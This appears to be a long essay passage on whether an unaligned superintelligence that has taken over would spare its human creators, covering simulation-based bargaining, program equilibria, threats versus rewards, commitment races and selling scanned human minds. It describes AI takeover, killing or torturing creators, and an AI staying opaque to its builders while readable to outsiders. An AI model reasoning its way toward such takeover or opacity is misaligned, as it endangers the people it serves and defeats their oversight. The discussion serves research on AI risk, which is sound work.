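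He thought it very generous to assume that winners would get within 50 bits of the truth by spending a ten-millionth of the universe on the problem, and thought 1,000 bits a reasonable guess. The winners would have to make up for this mismatch as well as for the rarity of success. If one branch in a billion succeeds and the mismatch is 50 bits, they would have to give about 10²⁴ stars for each star the AI gives up, several hundred times as many as the affectable universe contains.

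The gas analogy may exaggerate how hard prediction is, because the winners mainly need to predict the AI's goal. A physicist can predict a gas's temperature without locating any of its molecules. If AIs built by roughly human methods end up with one of a thousand goals, winners who gave every goal an equal chance could never underestimate the probability of one by more than a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. But if an AI's goal depends on accidents that differ between training runs, predicting it may be more like locating a molecule.

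Turchin argued that such mistakes cancel out. If the winners model the wrong AI, their model will be right for some other branch, and winners elsewhere will make the mistake that fits ours. That would help if the wrong models described real AIs, but Soares argued that most of them would not. Faville raised the more extreme possibility that, if every mathematical structure exists, uncountably many worlds might look equally attractive to potential traders, who could examine only a vanishing fraction of them.

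### If the AI is equally ignorant

Matolcsi's main reply was that the AI faces the same uncertainty. He asked Soares to imagine that only two AIs exist. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. Both know this much, but neither knows which world it is in. If the simulated AI gives up one planet, it will get ten, but the real AI will get nothing in return for giving one up. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the simulated AI and its world are quite unlike the real ones.

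Soares objected that the AIs in the example are told they are the only two, while a real AI would have to work out how likely its situation was. If the simulators choose among 2^N possible worlds, the chance that they simulated this particular one is 2^−N, so the AI should be almost certain that its world is real. Matolcsi answered that the AI must apply the same discount to the real world. It cannot derive from first principles that history would produce a planet with Earth's gravity or an AI company run by Sam Altman. Such details are as surprising in reality as in a simulation, so they do not change the odds that the AI is in a simulation.

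This reply works when the AI cannot tell whether physics produces its type. Suppose there are 1,024 plausible types of AI, but physics produces only one of them, and nobody can work out which. Half of all branches fail and produce that AI. Each of the others simulates one AI of a randomly chosen type and offers it ten planets for sparing its creators. From an AI's point of view, the chance that physics produces its type is one in 1,024, and so is the chance that a given successful branch chose its type. Because these chances are equal, it should think it is as likely to be simulated as real, and it should accept. But if it could calculate that physics produces its type, it would know that real AIs like it outnumber simulated ones by 1,024 to one, and it would refuse.

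The reply works less well for a trade without simulations. An AI that knows its world is real also knows that physics produces its type, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. If it follows ordinary EDT, it will count the whole mismatch against the payers. An updateless AI could still accept the trade, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned which types are real.

The argument then turned to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. It considers every program that could have produced an observer's experiences and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^−L, so shorter explanations count for more. No computer can carry it out in full. A commenter called dxu argued that an AI reasoning this way would rarely think it was in a simulation, because the programs that place it in one are longer. They have to specify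 the laws of physics and a branch, as a program that places the AI in the real world does, and then also find the simulation inside that branch.

Matolcsi thought the two programs would be about equally long, because one has to locate Earth and the other has to locate the planet running the simulation. Soares replied that the simulators could run any of 2^N simulations, so picking out the right one would take another N bits.

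By then, Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. While drafting the terms with Soares, he persuaded him that the entropy argument failed. However uncertain the simulators are, their choice of what to simulate is a physical event, so it need not add N bits to the description of the branch where it happens. AIs that cannot tell whether they are simulated will also control more resources in total if they all accept the offer, even if the simulators simulate far too wide a range of AIs. Each should therefore accept unless it can see some difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. Soares called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect".

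This did not satisfy dxu, who pointed out that most of the histories the simulators consider plausible happen nowhere in physics. An ideal reasoner could therefore expect most simulated worlds to differ detectably from real ones, and would conclude that it was not simulated if its world matched a real history and no simulation. But dxu admitted that this required telling a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no reasoner with limited computing power could do. Soares agreed that entropy might still make it hard to fool a superintelligence in practice, and that simulators would then have much less to bargain with. He considered the point mostly moot because the simulators could still use real aliens in their own territory.

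It is unclear whether Solomonoff induction favors unsimulated worlds over simulated ones. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out an argument by Christiano that it may favor simulated ones. If a simpler universe contains beings who simulate ours, a program that runs their universe and locates the simulation may be shorter than one that runs ours directly. Those beings could then alter their simulation to influence anyone who relied on Solomonoff induction. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives this argument some credence because Solomonoff induction does not expect to be "running on a computer", but still has many reservations. Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Christiano's conclusion does not really depend on Solomonoff induction.

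A program's length also depends on the programming language, and a 10-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. Program length therefore seems a poor way to settle what a young AI would believe. It matters more whether the AI is better than the civilisations offering to reward it at calculating what physics would produce. Matolcsi sees no reason why an AI that controls one planet should outdo a civilisation that controls galaxies.

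### Predicting a particular AI

Once the distant agents know which AI they are dealing with, they can run it and see what it does. They don't have to understand how it works, but they must put it in the situation it would really face. If its choice depends on small details, they could run it in a hundred slightly different situations and scale the reward to how often it spared its creators. Matolcsi is unsure whether anyone could accurately predict such a complex agent without creating something that has experiences.

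Another method is to prove what the AI will do from its code. The relevant mathematics comes from program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

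The simplest cooperative example for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if a player replaces one with a program that defects, the other defects too. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically and has one extra space in its code. Critch (2016) calls such programs fragile in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Civilisations that rewarded only AIs with code like their own would hardly ever reward a paperclip AI.

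FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, avoids this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of cooperation robust, because the programs don't have to be identical, and unexploitable, because such a program never cooperates with one that defects. A distant agent could similarly reward an AI only after proving that it would spare its creators.

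Proof can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose the distant agents can prove that an AI would spare its creators for only one in five of the AIs that would. If their logic is sound, they never prove it of an AI that would kill. The chance of a reward is then p = 0.2 for sparing and q = 0 for killing. If the reward is ten planets for each one given up, that is enough to give an AI reason to spare its creators, even though most AIs that do so would go unrewarded.

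### Avoiding an endless loop

Suppose distant agents reward the AI only if they predict that it will spare its creators, and the AI spares them only if it predicts the reward. If each side simulates the other, the distant agents' simulation of the AI contains a simulation of themselves, which contains another simulation of the AI, and so on forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives defection as a possible default for programs that never finish. Under that rule, two agents that would both gladly cooperate end up defecting.

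The easiest way to avoid an endless loop of mutual simulation is for one side to follow a simple rule. If the distant agents reward every AI that would spare its creators, the AI only has to know that rule, just as someone facing Newcomb's problem needs to know what the predictor does but not how it works. The AI can then reach a decision without simulating the agents, so their simulation of the AI also ends. This suits most versions of the argument, in which a young AI could not simulate a civilisation that owns galaxies.

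Proofs can break the loop even if both sides insist on checking. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DupocBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. One might expect them to defect, because each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate.

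The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of P, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The copies can therefore prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of P exists, and both copies find it without following an endless chain of predictions about predictions. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, and Critch extended it to programs that can search only up to a limit.

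Programs that simulate each other can also cooperate, if they sometimes do so without running a simulation. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program of this kind, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates immediately. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain averages about 100 programs.

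A defector gains little from this small opening. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, an opponent that always defects averages 0.02 points against the program, while one that cooperates with it averages 1. The method also works on programs that are hard to interpret, which is useful if nobody can read an AI's mind directly. But with more players, the number of simulations can grow too quickly. With three, each program may have to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 1 per cent, there are over 900 simulations at the tenth level and more at each level after that. The method might be manageable for a deal between one AI and one civilisation, but a large insurance pool would need a better method.

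Duclaux and colleagues have checked some of this theory by specifying a precise proof system for programs like DupocBot and formalising it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and co-authors had left that question open in 2022. But these programs are only a few lines long, and proving what a superintelligence will do could be extraordinarily hard, even for a very advanced civilisation. Distant agents could make the task easier by looking for one small part of the AI that determines whether it spares people, instead of trying to predict everything it does.

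### When the payers know only part of the story

Distant agents will often lack the AI's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues model a similar situation by giving each program a set of probabilities for what its opponent might be. The game is the same as one with known code if those probabilities single out one program, and it reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they carry no information about the opponent. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. More cooperation also emerged in a simple model of evolution, in which higher-scoring programs become more common. This suggests partial knowledge can be useful, although the programs were far simpler than the agents in the sparing argument.

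*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that know only how similar they are to each other. Knowing this could help two paperclip AIs predict each other, but it is much less help to an AI trying to predict a civilisation with quite different goals. Civilisations that would reward an AI for sparing its creators may do better to study many AIs and use their behaviour to predict others like them.

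This creates a free-rider problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 similarly designed AIs spare their creators, and the distant agents reward all 1,000. The 100 that kill their creators are rewarded too. An LDT AI in the group gains by sparing its creators only if the same reasoning also determines what enough of the others do. An EDT AI may treat its own choice as evidence about the group, but one case in 1,000 might be weak evidence. The distant agents could reduce the problem by dividing the AIs by features that affect the decision, such as whether they follow CDT or care about paperclips in other worlds.

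A large reward makes up for many random prediction errors, as in Newcomb's problem, but not for a method that cannot distinguish AIs that spare their creators from AIs that kill them. If the distant agents mistake a whole class of AIs for killers, p and q are both close to zero for that class, and a larger reward makes no difference.

An AI might also influence how predictable it is. Soares argued that it could be readable to sophisticated agents while remaining opaque to the humans who built it. He was unsure how much opacity would benefit the AI, since the complexity that lets it exploit naive partners may also drive away partners who struggle to follow its reasoning. Opacity matters less in a bargain with distant agents than in one with the AI's creators, because the distant agents may be far better than humans at understanding an AI's reasoning.

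An AI that wants to be rewarded for sparing its creators has a reason to make that decision simple. If it adopts a firm rule early, and small differences in its history would not have changed that rule, distant agents may need only a rough model of the AI to predict what it will do. Matolcsi's demand that the AI rewrite itself before it becomes much smarter would have a similar effect, because those agents would not have to predict everything a far more capable successor might think of.

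### What the AI can know about the payers

The AI must also predict the distant agents, and it has less evidence to work from than they do. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be very good at predicting distant agents. If its choice does not depend on what those agents would actually do, they gain nothing by rewarding it.

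The payers therefore face an inequality of their own. Let v be how much they value the survival of the creators and R how much they pay, both in planets and weighted by measure. If a is the chance that the AI spares its creators when civilisations like theirs pay, and b the chance when they do not, paying is worthwhile when

(a − b) × v > R.

If distant agents value a surviving Earth as much as 100 planets and give the AI ten, they gain only if their policy makes the AI more than 10 percentage points more likely to spare people. An AI that spared everyone in the vague hope of a reward would save its creators, but agents who understood this could keep their planets. An AI that foresaw this would stop expecting a reward.

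Greenblatt thought a clear, binding commitment might solve this problem, because even a young AI could understand it without predicting a whole civilisation. But a commitment made on Earth would not save the people here unless aliens or humans in other branches made similar commitments and the AI inferred that they had.

The AI could use what it knows about its own world to predict distant agents. It might learn from physics whether other branches or distant regions are likely to exist. It could study human history to see how easily things might have gone differently, and so estimate how often similar civilisations keep control of their AIs. It could also read what people wrote before the takeover, including Matolcsi's promise to pay, though it would also see from the comments on his post that some people doubt such promises.

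One commenter expected an AI to ignore a message of this kind in its training data, because so much else there is nonsense. A message from someone with obvious power over the AI's world would be more convincing, but it would also reveal that a powerful agent was nearby. As a compromise, the commenter imagined a signal from so far away that its light could only just reach the AI and its senders never could. Even then, the commenter thought the AI should suspect a simulation, because the coincidence would be so great.

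Matolcsi compares the AI's task to predicting what humans will approve of, which it already does in training. He expects it to be good at this, although he admits that predicting people it has never dealt with would be harder. The comparison is more useful for working out what distant humans would want than whether they exist or would give the AI anything in return, because the AI gets constant feedback in training and will never get any from them.

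Human trading partners are at least easier to model than most others. An AI on Earth can study billions of people and enormous amounts of human writing, but it has no similar evidence about intelligent descendants of crows or crocodiles in other worlds. Another commenter doubted that this advantage was decisive, because going from no such trade to trading with hypothetical humans in another branch is a bigger step than going from those humans to hypothetical crows.

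Humans may also be bad at guessing how a superintelligence would think about other possible worlds. One commenter compared the discussion to particle physics before 2012, when physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson but many also expected other new particles that were never found. An AI might likewise think about other worlds in ways that nobody in the debate has considered.

The AI would not have to decide immediately, though. At Ord's rate, an AI that waited a day before making Earth uninhabitable would lose only about one part in 1.8 trillion of the affectable universe. An AI in secure control could therefore, without losing much, spend a long time investigating whether distant agents might reward it for sparing its creators.

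## Threats and rewards

Distant agents could give an AI a reason to spare its creators by rewarding it if it does or punishing it if it doesn't. Soares expects a superintelligence to accept rewards and ignore threats. If he is right, a scheme that the AI regards as a threat won't protect the creators, however severe the punishment.

### Better or worse than being left alone

A threat is a commitment to harm another agent, made only to change what that agent does, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. A reward is a commitment to benefit the other agent for the same purpose. Harm and benefit need a baseline, and the natural one is what the other agent would have got if the first had never tried to influence it. A neighbour who offers you $100 to mow a lawn is offering a reward. A neighbour who will smash your $100 window unless you mow the lawn is making a threat.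 In both cases you are $100 better off if you mow than if you don't, but the second neighbour leaves you worse off than if you had never met.

It also matters whether carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it. In 1984 Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Carrying out a warning would be worse for the person who receives it but not for the person who gave it. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a forum post about how LDT agents should bargain, gives the example of a mortgage. A lender that repossesses a house is protecting its own money, so a borrower who ignores the lender's warning on principle will lose the house.

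Offering the AI ten planets for sparing people is a reward on this definition. If the AI kills its creators, the agents offering the planets make it no paperclips, just as if they had never tried to influence it.

Matolcsi would give a simulated AI a server after it refused, which is not a threat either. The simulators would not have created this AI if they had not wanted to influence AIs. The AI loses no paperclips by refusing, and if it cares about its own survival, a server is better than nothing. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi adds that an AI with almost any goal would probably be glad that its simulated copies existed.

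It is less clear whether Nelson's plan to switch off simulated AIs is a threat. A short life is probably no worse for the AI than never existing, and switching off the simulation saves the simulators resources. But if they would otherwise have run the same simulation to study history and left the AI alone, switching it off would deprive the AI of a longer life. The AI has almost no way to learn what its simulators would have done, so it may not know whether anyone is threatening it.

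The answer can also depend on how an AI counts its copies. In Matolcsi's test for AIs with limited goals, a simulated copy is certain to survive if it hands over power, has a 50 per cent chance if it leaves people alone, and has at most a 25 per cent chance if it harms them. Suppose again that there are two simulated copies for every real AI, and that the real one survives whatever it does.

| Situation | Expected number of survivors | Average chance of survival |
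|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs simulations | 1 out of 1 | 100 per cent |
| The AI hands over power | 3 out of 3 | 100 per cent |
| The AI leaves people alone | 2 out of 3 | 67 per cent |
| The AI harms people | At most 1.5 out of 3 | At most 50 per cent |

An AI that wants as many copies as possible to survive can gain from the scheme even if it refuses. But an AI that wants the best chance of surviving, whichever copy it turns out to be, was certain to survive before the simulators interfered. It now has to give up power to be certain again, so to this AI the scheme looks like a threat. This is a problem for Matolcsi because running many simulations helps mainly with AIs that care about their own survival.

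Simulators could also punish an AI that exists only because they made it. If they make its life worse than never having existed, they have put it below the baseline. Matolcsi's rule that a created AI should end up satisfied with having been created would prevent this. The rule doesn't solve the problem of averaging, because every copy could be satisfied with its own life while the original AI still wished that nobody had made the copies.

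### Why an LDT agent might refuse

Soares considers a plan to punish an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Humans who survive in a small share of futures would run a great many copies of the AI there and set a copy's reward to 0 if it tries to betray them. This plan is a threat because carrying it out uses resources and gains the humans nothing once the AI has refused to comply.

A CDT agent that believes it faces this threat gives in if the punishment would be worse than giving in. An LDT agent compares the policies of giving in and refusing. Soares thinks that an AI with a policy of giving in will attract threats and end up with many copies that get half the maximum reward on average. An AI that refuses will very probably exist only once and get the full reward, because nobody gains by threatening it.

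The argument depends on how much refusing reduces the number of threats. Let d be what the AI gives up by yielding, and h what it loses if it refuses and the punishment follows. Let y be the chance that somebody threatens an AI that yields, and n the chance that somebody threatens one that refuses. Refusing is better when

n × h < y × d, or n/y < d/h.

Suppose someone will destroy ten of the AI's planets unless it gives up one. Refusing saves planets overall only if AIs that refuse receive fewer than a tenth as many threats as AIs that yield.

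Soares thinks an AI would receive very few effective threats, because the humans would have to examine the AI, see that it definitely won't give in, and still spend resources on punishing it. People who make a threat because it might work do not meet this condition, since they would drop the threat once they knew it had failed. And if the humans would run the low-reward copies whatever the AI did, yielding would not protect it.

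That leaves people stubborn enough to punish AIs that refuse, and only those AIs, even when they know the punishment is useless. Soares doubts that an AI would yield to them either. If it did, other agents would have a reason to damage their own reasoning, hide the evidence and appear equally stubborn. He accepts that an LDT agent could give in if it expected never to meet anyone who would exploit this, but his "pretty-strong guess" is that the real world isn't like that.

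An agent that offers a reward has to deliver it if the AI complies, whereas an agent that makes a threat has to carry it out only if the AI refuses. Suppose that delivering the reward and carrying out the threat would each use up ten planets, and that the AI complies 99 per cent of the time. On average, the reward uses up 9.9 planets and the threat only 0.1. If the AI complies 1 per cent of the time, these figures are reversed. An AI known for giving in is therefore a tempting target, because many agents can threaten it while expecting to use up very little.

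*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is likely, contrasts extortion with ordinary bargaining. Giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain does not encourage others to do harm. A threatener may gain by carrying out a threat that has failed, because doing so makes later threats more credible. This could matter even between worlds, if other potential victims can predict who carries out threats.

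Rewards, like threats, have to be carried out after the AI has chosen, when doing so can no longer change its choice. But agents who reliably reward AIs for sparing humans get more surviving humans in return, while agents who carry out threats against AIs that always refuse to give in gain nothing.

### Binding oneself first

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong argued that an AI could defeat Nelson's plan by making itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, so Nelson would lose his apparent advantage of moving first.

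One reply was that the simulators could also commit themselves in advance. If they would switch off the AI whether or not they expected it to blind itself, an AI that foresaw this might decide not to blind itself. Another was that deterrence is certain to fail only if every AI learns to ignore threats from everyone, including agents it considers irrational, and if the simulation counts as a threat, which Matolcsi's offer to a paperclip AI does not.

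An AI that avoided threats by making itself unable to think about simulators would also be unable to accept rewards from them, such as ten planets. It might therefore kill its creators even though somebody had offered it a generous reward for sparing them. To ignore threats and still accept rewards, the AI would have to work out what each simulator would have done otherwise, which requires the understanding it was trying to avoid.

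If each side gains by binding itself before the other does, both have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) analyses this for agents he calls consequentialists, which judge options only by their expected results and ignore how they arose. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

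Agents in different worlds have no shared clock, so moving first means committing before learning or working out what the other will do. An AI that thinks carefully about distant agents may discover their commitments and feel pressure to adapt to them. One that commits early avoids this pressure but knows much less about what it is committing to. Kokotajlo illustrates the risk of early commitment with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

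The same pressure could make a young AI less patient. It loses very little territory by taking a day to investigate agents that might reward it, but it may fear that investigating will expose it to threats. It could then commit to ignoring everyone in other worlds before it understands what they are offering.

### Has anyone derived the refusal?

FDT recommends refusal in simple blackmail puzzles, where by assumption the blackmailer predicts the victim's response and acts on it. Its recommendation is much less clear when both sides choose policies and either could refuse to adapt to the other.

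Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who appears committed. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If someone demands $6 and the fair share is $5, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and so would gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

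Samin applies this strategy to threats. Suppose a threatener gains D if the AI yields and spends K on punishing it otherwise. If the AI yields with probability z, threatening it doesn't pay when

z × D < (1 − z) × K, or z < K / (D + K).

If distant humans value Earth as much as 100 planets and would use one planet for a penalty, the AI should yield less than 1 per cent of the time. If the penalty took 100 planets, the AI could yield just under half the time. An AI that followed this rule would therefore rarely spare Earth in response to a threat that used few planets. The AI also has to know the humans' payoffs, and Samin advises it not to give in if it knows nothing about them.

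Neither proposal derives refusal from a general decision theory. Dai told Kokotajlo that he had been thinking about commitment races since 2009 without much progress, and that he did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's Ultimatum strategy. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and did not claim to have worked one out from first principles. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* asked whether anyone could derive its results mathematically from a version of LDT, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

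The same commenter asked what an LDT driver should do about a boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should swerve, but then other agents have a reason to disguise themselves as boulders. Samin replied that LDT agents swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody made to influence them. This rule works only if the agent can tell the two apart. An AI thinking about a distant civilisation would have to infer whether that civilisation was naturally vindictive or had made itself vindictive to win concessions.

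A commenter pointed out that the two sides face much the same problem. The AI wants to refuse no matter what the threatener does, so that the threatener gives up, while the threatener wants to make threats no matter what the AI does, so that the AI gives in. Cooperation among potential victims might favour refusal, but the commenter thought other factors could favour threats. The commenter also recommended the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs.

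Anthony DiGiovanni, who works at the Center, similarly argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken, with both choosing at once. Each may stand firm because it expects the other to swerve. Even if they share a decision theory, they can start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet and so adopt incompatible policies.

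Parfit thought it could be rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore a particular threat when doing so would be disastrous and help nobody. He imagined being enslaved on a desert island by someone with a bomb who always carries out threats. He frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores them. The other person then forgets this, demands a coconut and, when Parfit refuses, blows them both up. LDT's defenders would reject Parfit's distinction between the disposition and the act, but a superintelligence might accept it.

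*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), which uses ASI for artificial superintelligence, proposes that each agent should make a fair commitment before simulating anyone else. Its author later put the chance that this works at 75 per cent, and three days after that reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception to its commitment for opponents who bound themselves before they knew about the exception, which seems harmless because the exception can't encourage opponents to bind themselves if they don't know about it. But if enough agents make the exception, those who bind themselves early without thinking it through will win.

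### When both sides have bound themselves

The same post describes a rule meant to limit the damage from incompatible demands. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus another half a per cent of the total for every per cent by which its own final share falls short of its demand. The loss is small if both demand 51 per cent, which leaves each with 47, but it grows quickly as the demands rise. If both demand 60 per cent, as in an example in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), each ends up with only 20.

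DiGiovanni's own approach changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied agents that can read each other's programs, and constructed strategies that leave each side with at least what it would get by conceding fully to the other. If each side demands 60 per cent, each gets at least 40 per cent. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the work, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe these strategies as "plausibly individually incentivized", meaning that each agent would plausibly choose them for its own benefit.

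The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The agents have to commit independently and verify how their opponents would have behaved in other circumstances. They must also not expect opponents who reject the scheme to bargain harder in response to it. DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that it was unclear how far these assumptions could be relaxed, and that one of the published algorithms needed reworking because it invited exploitation. He expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but he doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. The theory would be a poor fit for a newly victorious AI dealing with a civilisation it can barely model, because the AI couldn't check the other side's program.

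### Agents who want humans harmed

Even an AI that never gives in to threats could accept a reward for cruelty. If a distant agent offers it ten planets to torture its creators, accepting leaves it better off than it would be without the offer. Soares's argument gives it no reason to refuse. In the comments on that argument, Dai suggested that aliens with a frightening morality might want to influence what happens to human bodies and minds.

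Hostile agents could also threaten the people who would otherwise reward AIs. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes a successful humanity in 2050 that simulates histories in which things went wrong. One of the simulated AIs announces that it will eventually simulate these humans too, and torture them if they are not making paperclips. Switching it off won't help, because a similar AI may exist elsewhere. The humans check its code, find that the threat is real and comply. The AI then demands that humanity also go extinct, partly because this makes paperclips without extinction seem like a reasonable compromise.

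The remedy proposed there is that humans, before running any such simulation, commit to not giving in to threats. This precaution would matter a great deal for Matolcsi's scheme, which requires people to study many hostile AIs closely. Dai pointed out that a threatener could even demand that its victims build an AI with the threatener's goals and let it take over.

Payers also have to consider whether the AI they are paying is making a threat. A paperclip AI that would kill humans for their atoms isn't threatening the payers, because it would do so even if the payers did not exist. They are buying a change in its behaviour. But an AI with no use for Earth might prepare to torture people there only because distant humans would pay to prevent it. Paying more to more dangerous AIs would encourage such threats.

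Matolcsi partly avoids the problem by offering ten planets to any AI that leaves people alone, including one that never wanted to harm them. But if an AI cared about delay, he would find out how much it expected to lose and offer significantly more. An AI could then gain by having, or appearing to have, goals that made it lose more by sparing people. To prevent this, those making offers would have to know what the AI would have wanted if nobody had been willing to make one.

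### The moral case against penalties

Matolcsi opposes penalties mainly for moral reasons. He thinks it is wrong to deliberately make the world as bad as possible by another agent's standards, even if that agent isn't sentient in a way that matters, and worse if it is. Yudkowsky likewise says he does not look for ways to threaten an opponent back by turning its goals against it.

Another moral objection to threats is that they do more harm than rewards when they fail. If a civilisation runs a million simulations and the AI refuses a reward in all of them, the simulators simply keep the planets they offered. If they have instead committed to torturing any AI that refuses, they torture a million minds without saving anyone.

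One commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objects to rewards as well as threats, arguing that it is manipulative to arrange the world so that another agent's values lead it to do what you want. The commenter prefers negotiation that helps each side make an informed choice, and thinks agents could do something similar just by reasoning about each other. Agents offering rewards from another branch might meet that standard by making an honest offer. Matolcsi's simulators would find it harder, because their offer works only while the AI doesn't know whether its world is real.

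## Rival offers and the prospects of a general norm

Premise 6 requires the offer for sparing humans to beat rival offers as well as make up for what the AI gives up. Soares doubts it would. Distant agents could care about a huge number of things, and he asks why they would offer anything for humans rather than for giant gold obelisks. He suspects they would divide their small stock of concern among so many goals that their offer for giving the AI's creators a star system would not beat the others, even if the AI were willing to trade star systems.

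### Who bids against humans?

Sparing the creators would compete with other causes for the resources that distant civilisations offer. Suppose one such civilisation, whose world has the same measure as the AI's, sets aside a millionth of its universe to influence AIs elsewhere. If it supports a thousand causes equally, the creators' share is a billionth of the universe, which at Ord's rate would compensate an AI for about five years of delay. If it supports a million causes, their share is a trillionth, which would compensate for less than two days.

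Buyers also compete for what the AI owns, but obelisks are a weaker rival than they seem, because an AI can build them anywhere and can spare its creators only where they live. If somebody offers five planets of paperclips for one planet of obelisks, the AI can accept and use some other planet. Sparing Earth would mean giving up more paperclips only if buyers wanted more obelisks than the AI had room for. Leaving Earth alone would then lose the AI five planets' worth of paperclips, and the loss from a delay would grow by the same factor, because every lost galaxy could have held obelisks too. Demand would have to be vast to fill the affectable universe, which has about 2 × 10²¹ stars. More direct competition comes from agents who want something else done with the humans themselves, including agents who would trade to have them harmed.

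Soares also thinks that distant agents would be trading in the wrong place. Paperclips take the fewest resources to make in a universe where an AI is already making them, and flourishing civilisations take the fewest to create where an aligned AI is already in charge. This argument, like the total utilitarian case against trading between branches, has less force against traders like Matolcsi, who want particular people to survive.

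### Selling stored minds to the neighbours

Soares finds it simpler to hope that aliens in our own universe will buy human minds. The AI would scan people's brains before its industry killed them, store the scans and offer them to any civilisation it later met. A sympathetic buyer could pay in paperclips, run the minds and give them somewhere to live. Even a CDT agent could see a reason to do this, because it is ordinary trade. The buyer would also know which AI it was dealing with, so it would not have to guess what AIs in other worlds want. Soares thinks people who hope for a rescue should discuss this version first, because bargaining across worlds is easier to get confused about and does not make the aliens any kinder.

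A very small reward would be enough to make storing scans worthwhile for the AI. Even if storage took a trillionth of its resources, more than Greenblatt guesses, and the AI had only a 1 per cent chance of ever meeting a buyer, it would gain on average if the buyer gave it more than a ten-billionth of its universe, or about two galaxies. It might have to wait a long time, though. If the nearest aliens are 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi guesses, and set out at the same time as the AI, the two would not meet for at least 50 million years.

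Soares does not consider this a good outcome. Humanity would lose everything it could have reached and would depend on the competence and compassion of strangers. The buyers might revive people in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or alter their minds first, and the AI could sell the same mind several times.

The AI could also offer scans instead of living people. If buyers would give as much for a stored mind, the AI has no reason to keep the person alive. One commenter on Soares's argument suggested that some aliens might think survival requires physical continuity, and so offer something for living humans instead. In another discussion, a commenter proposed housing everyone in a space station, with an apartment each, which would take about a billionth of Earth's mass. This commenter thought a young AI should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it is in a simulation and about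 a 10 per cent chance of meeting aliens. If having preserved humans would matter one time in ten in either case, preserving them would reduce the risk to the AI by about 2 percentage points. Nobody has evidence for these numbers, but if they are roughly right, an AI worried about its own survival might spend resources on keeping humans alive rather than only storing them.

### Cooperation without a particular payer

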